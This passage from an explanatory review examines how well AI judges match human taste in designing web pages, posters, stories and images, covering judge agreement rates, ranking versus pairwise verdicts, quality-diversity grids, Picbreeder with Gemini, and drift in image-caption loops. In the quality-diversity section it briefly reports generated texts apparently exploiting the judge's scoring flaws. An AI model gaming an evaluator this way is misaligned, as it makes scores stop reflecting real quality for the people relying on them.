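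The study also tested whether a judge's comments help. Three models tried to repair damaged pages with and without their own diagnosis of the problem. Including a correct diagnosis raised the success rate by 9 to 24 percentage points, while including a wrong one lowered Kimi-K3's success rate by 17.5 points. Even the best model identified the damaged page, the kind of fault and its exact location in only 24.7% of cases, so a search that relies on such comments will receive many bad ones.

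Posters, logos and other graphic designs seem to be harder still. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had two groups of five professional designers compare the work of four image models. Six open-weight judges and three specialised scoring models matched the majority of a group on 50% to 54% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Zhu and colleagues report 74% for a single designer, but they count the designer's own vote as part of the majority, so the figure would be 69% even if all five designers chose at random.

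The published vote splits allow a fairer comparison. They imply that two designers agree on 58% of pairs, and that one designer matches the majority of the other four about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. The judges did worse than that, but the gap is much smaller than it looks when they are compared with the 74%. A small model trained on the designers' choices reached 61%.

Designers agreed most about whether the requested text appeared correctly (61% of pairs) and least about colour harmony (55%). The majority's preferences contained fewer cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) than chance would produce, which fits a weak shared taste with a lot of individual variation. Camps with opposite tastes would have produced more cycles than chance. If so, a larger panel would give a more stable verdict, and a judge could learn to predict it.

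Newer judges seem to be improving. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), a paper on interface usability, GPT-5.4 agreed with the human majority with a kappa of 0.48 and GPT-5.5 with a kappa of 0.59. Pairs of experts averaged 0.72.

### Why rankings can agree when single verdicts don't

Some benchmarks report much closer agreement with people when ranking the *systems* that produce the designs. *ArtifactsBench* (2025), by Tencent's Hunyuan team, runs each page, takes screenshots before, during and after an interaction, and has a judge score ten aspects of the result. Its ranking of models was 94.4% consistent with that of WebDev Arena, where the public votes on pairs of web pages. In *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (2025), a benchmark's ranking of ten models correlated at 0.98 with a public leaderboard. On single pairs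 of designs, its GPT judge agreed with people 80.9% of the time, while people agreed with one another 68.7% of the time.

A ranking averages over many pairs, which removes most of the disagreement about individual designs. Suppose people prefer system A's page to system B's on 60% of requests, and the judge does so on 58%. Suppose also that the judge has no idea *which* of A's pages people like. The two will then agree on a single pair with probability

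$$0.6 \times 0.58 + 0.4 \times 0.42 = 0.516,$$

which is hardly better than tossing a coin. But over 1,000 requests, the judge will almost certainly put A first, as people do. This judge would be useful for choosing a system and nearly useless for guiding a search, which often has to choose between pages from the same system.

*ArtifactsBench* also reports that its best judge agreed with front-end engineers on 91% of single pairs. This isn't directly comparable with the 70% agreement in *WebDevJudge*. The engineers' verdicts were medians of several ratings, which are steadier than one person's. The pairs also came from six models, some of which may have been far apart in ability, and that would make the pairs easier to judge than the close choices in a search.

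The problem with the theatre's booking page also occurs in this benchmark, where half of the ten aspects concern the code. The model o3-mini ranked slightly higher on the benchmark than in the public vote because its code was robust and easy to extend, which voters may not notice or care about.

A high rank is also weak evidence of absolute quality. *BrickBench* (2026) has AI agents design toy-brick models, rates them in a tournament judged by an AI model, and checks the ratings against 4,080 human judgments. In a separate test, five people familiar with LEGO design saw an agent's model next to a person's and picked out the human one in 323 of 360 cases. The agents' models mostly matched the request but lacked the proportions and surface detail of human work.

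### A grid of styles

A designer often wants several good options in different styles, which a search for the single highest score won't provide. *Quality-diversity search* looks for the best candidate of each kind. Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, were early users of a language model to judge both the quality and the kind. They tested the method on writing, but it would work the same way for posters sorted from plain to ornate. To write short stories about a spy and a politician, it ran like this:

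1. The researchers divided the range from horror to romance into 20 cells and supplied three example stories.
2. The system picked a story at random from the filled cells and put it in a prompt, and a model wrote a new one.
3. A judge answered whether the new story was good and on topic. The probability it gave to "yes" became the quality score.
4. The judge also answered whether the story was romance or horror, and the probabilities determined its cell.
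5. The story entered the cell if it was empty or if the current occupant had a lower score. Otherwise the system discarded it.
6. The loop repeated 2,000 times.

The sum of each cell's best score measures both quality and variety. By the judge's scores, the method clearly beat every alternative on this sum.

Human ratings only partly confirmed the gain. The researchers and their colleagues rated texts without knowing which method had produced them, then calculated a version of the total from those ratings. The grid search scored 0.772 and simple sampling from a fixed prompt scored 0.767, which is practically a tie. The sampled texts had a higher average quality, 4.13 out of 5 compared with 3.90 for the grid search. A search that selected only for the judge's quality score did worse than both, with a total of 0.650 and an average quality of 3.53. Each figure is based on only about 15 texts,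 so the differences are uncertain.

The grid may have helped because a story competes only with others in its own cell. If the judge overrates gory endings, for instance, stories that have them can take over the horror cells but not the romance ones. The grid doesn't protect against a flaw that texts in every style can exploit, such as a phrase that always raises the score. Bradley and colleagues found that the judge's scores generally tracked people's ratings, but not among the very highest-scoring texts, and suspected that some texts were exploiting the judge. A later experiment with GPT-4 filled a grid of poems much better than random generation did. However, GPT-4 wrote, sorted and scored the poems, so the result has the same weakness as MADE's chart scores.

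A grid also produces variety only along the lines that someone chose in advance. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, removed the grid and let a model follow its own preferences. They rebuilt Picbreeder, the website where people bred images by picking favourites, and put Gemini 2.5 Pro in the users' place. In each session, Gemini chose a starting image, selected parents for 20 generations and published one result. These are some of the averages after 2,000 sessions, with higher numbers better:

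| Who chose the images | Recognisable objects | Visual variety | Variety of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picbreeder's users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Gemini | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini, with a quarter of selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Gemini, with 1,000 different personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

On its own, Gemini produced images that were easier to recognise than those from random choice, but hardly more varied. It kept choosing the same parents and published dozens of near-copies. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse and kept trying to perfect particular images.

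Prompting for 1,000 personalities raised the measured variety of subject above that of the human collection, but this may overstate the improvement, because 10% to 20% of the images were noisy patterns that showed nothing recognisable. Earle and colleagues suspect that these patterns misled Gemini, which wrote the captions used to measure variety. Gemini may have described the patterns in many different ways, so that they counted as different subjects. The study did not use human raters to compare the collections, and the researchers recommend that future studies do so.

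### Stock images without any score

Images can become alike even when nothing selects them, so Gemini's repetition may not be a fault in its taste. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had one model draw an image from a text, another describe the image, and the first draw the new description. They repeated this for 100 rounds from each of 100 varied starting texts, at each of seven settings for the randomness of the descriptions.

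One run began with a prime minister studying papers on a fragile peace deal and ended with a luxurious red room. Across all 700 runs, the results fell into about 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. The exact number depends on the grouping method, but the repetition is obvious in the images. Increasing the randomness didn't prevent it. When Hintze and colleagues tried 16 pairings of image generator and describing model, the final images again fell into groups of similar scenes. The describing model had far more influence than the generator on how much the content changed between rounds.

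The loop had no score, judge or choice of parents, so drift can occur without an evaluator. It probably happened because each description left out some of the unusual details and the image model filled the gaps with something common. The models were small and are now old, but *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) found a similar pattern, with successive images in such a loop generally very similar from the second round on.

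Some of the sameness exists before any loop begins. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports that Midjourney produced the same picture, a woman with a bird in place of a hat, for quite different prompts. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), the much newer GPT-Image-2 kept drawing rings and hearts for "marriage" and open arms or released birds for "freedom".

Replacing the judge can't remove drift that comes from the generator. To separate the generator's effect from the judge's, a team could run the same search with parents chosen at random. Any drift in that run comes from the generator, and only the additional drift when the judge chooses the parents comes from selection.

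### Can people's votes mislead too?

A person's first preference may also be a poor guide to design quality. Someone choosing quickly between two pages can see their length, polish and decoration, but has to use a page to find out whether it works. The misleading bus chart could likewise win a vote because its exaggerated difference looks more interesting. A convincing write-up misled even CodeScientist's expert reviewers.

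Public votes show signs of haste. *RSI Arena* (2026), where visitors choose between two written answers, counted a vote only if the voter had time to read both. This check and others for unreliable votes left 1,291 of 1,685 votes. Li and colleagues had experts judge 100 pairs of web pages on which the public had already voted. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with each other 91% of the time but with the original voters only 77%.

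The voters may not have been wrong, since each had written the request and may have known better than the experts what they wanted. These figures also don't measure how much of the gap comes from length or decoration. To measure that, researchers would have to show voters two versions of a page with the same content and functions, one of them longer or more decorated, ask which they prefer, and ask again after they had used both.

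People's standards can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies this in votes from Chatbot Arena, where the public judged many of the same fixed models for months. If voters become harder to please, they may reject a design in June that they would have approved in January. A fair comparison of designs therefore needs all the votes to come from the same period.

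### A fair contest between model and designer

None of these studies runs the same design search twice, once with a model choosing and once with a person. Such an experiment could work as follows:

1. Collect about 200 real briefs, and use the same generator, starting designs and number of candidates for every search.
2. For each brief, run one search in which a designer picks the parents, one in which a judge does, and one in which they are picked at random. Stop after 20 generations, before the designer gets tired.
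3. Save the best design from generations 5, 10 and 20 of each search, and require all of them to pass the same software tests.
4. Have other designers compare the results without knowing how each was made, and say which they would give to the client.
5. Have the intended users try the designs. For the bus chart, ask passengers how much the wait has changed.

*Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026) shows that the blind comparison is practical. Twelve designers made 1,019 comparisons on 185 tasks, each time picking the set of designs they would hand to a client. Designers should also be able to reject both options. Voters comparing 3D models in *3DCodeBench* (2026) called both bad in 199 of 2,508 cases, and counting those as ties would hide the failures.

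With one independent comparison per brief, 200 briefs would give about an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 60% to 40%. If the judge's designs did no better than the random search's, the judge's taste would not be improving the results. If the judge's designs matched the designer's at generation 5 but lost to them at generation 20, and the random search showed no similar decline, the judge would be useful only for short searches. If the other designers preferred the judge's choices but passengers misread the charts, the designers' votes would have been the wrong measure of quality.
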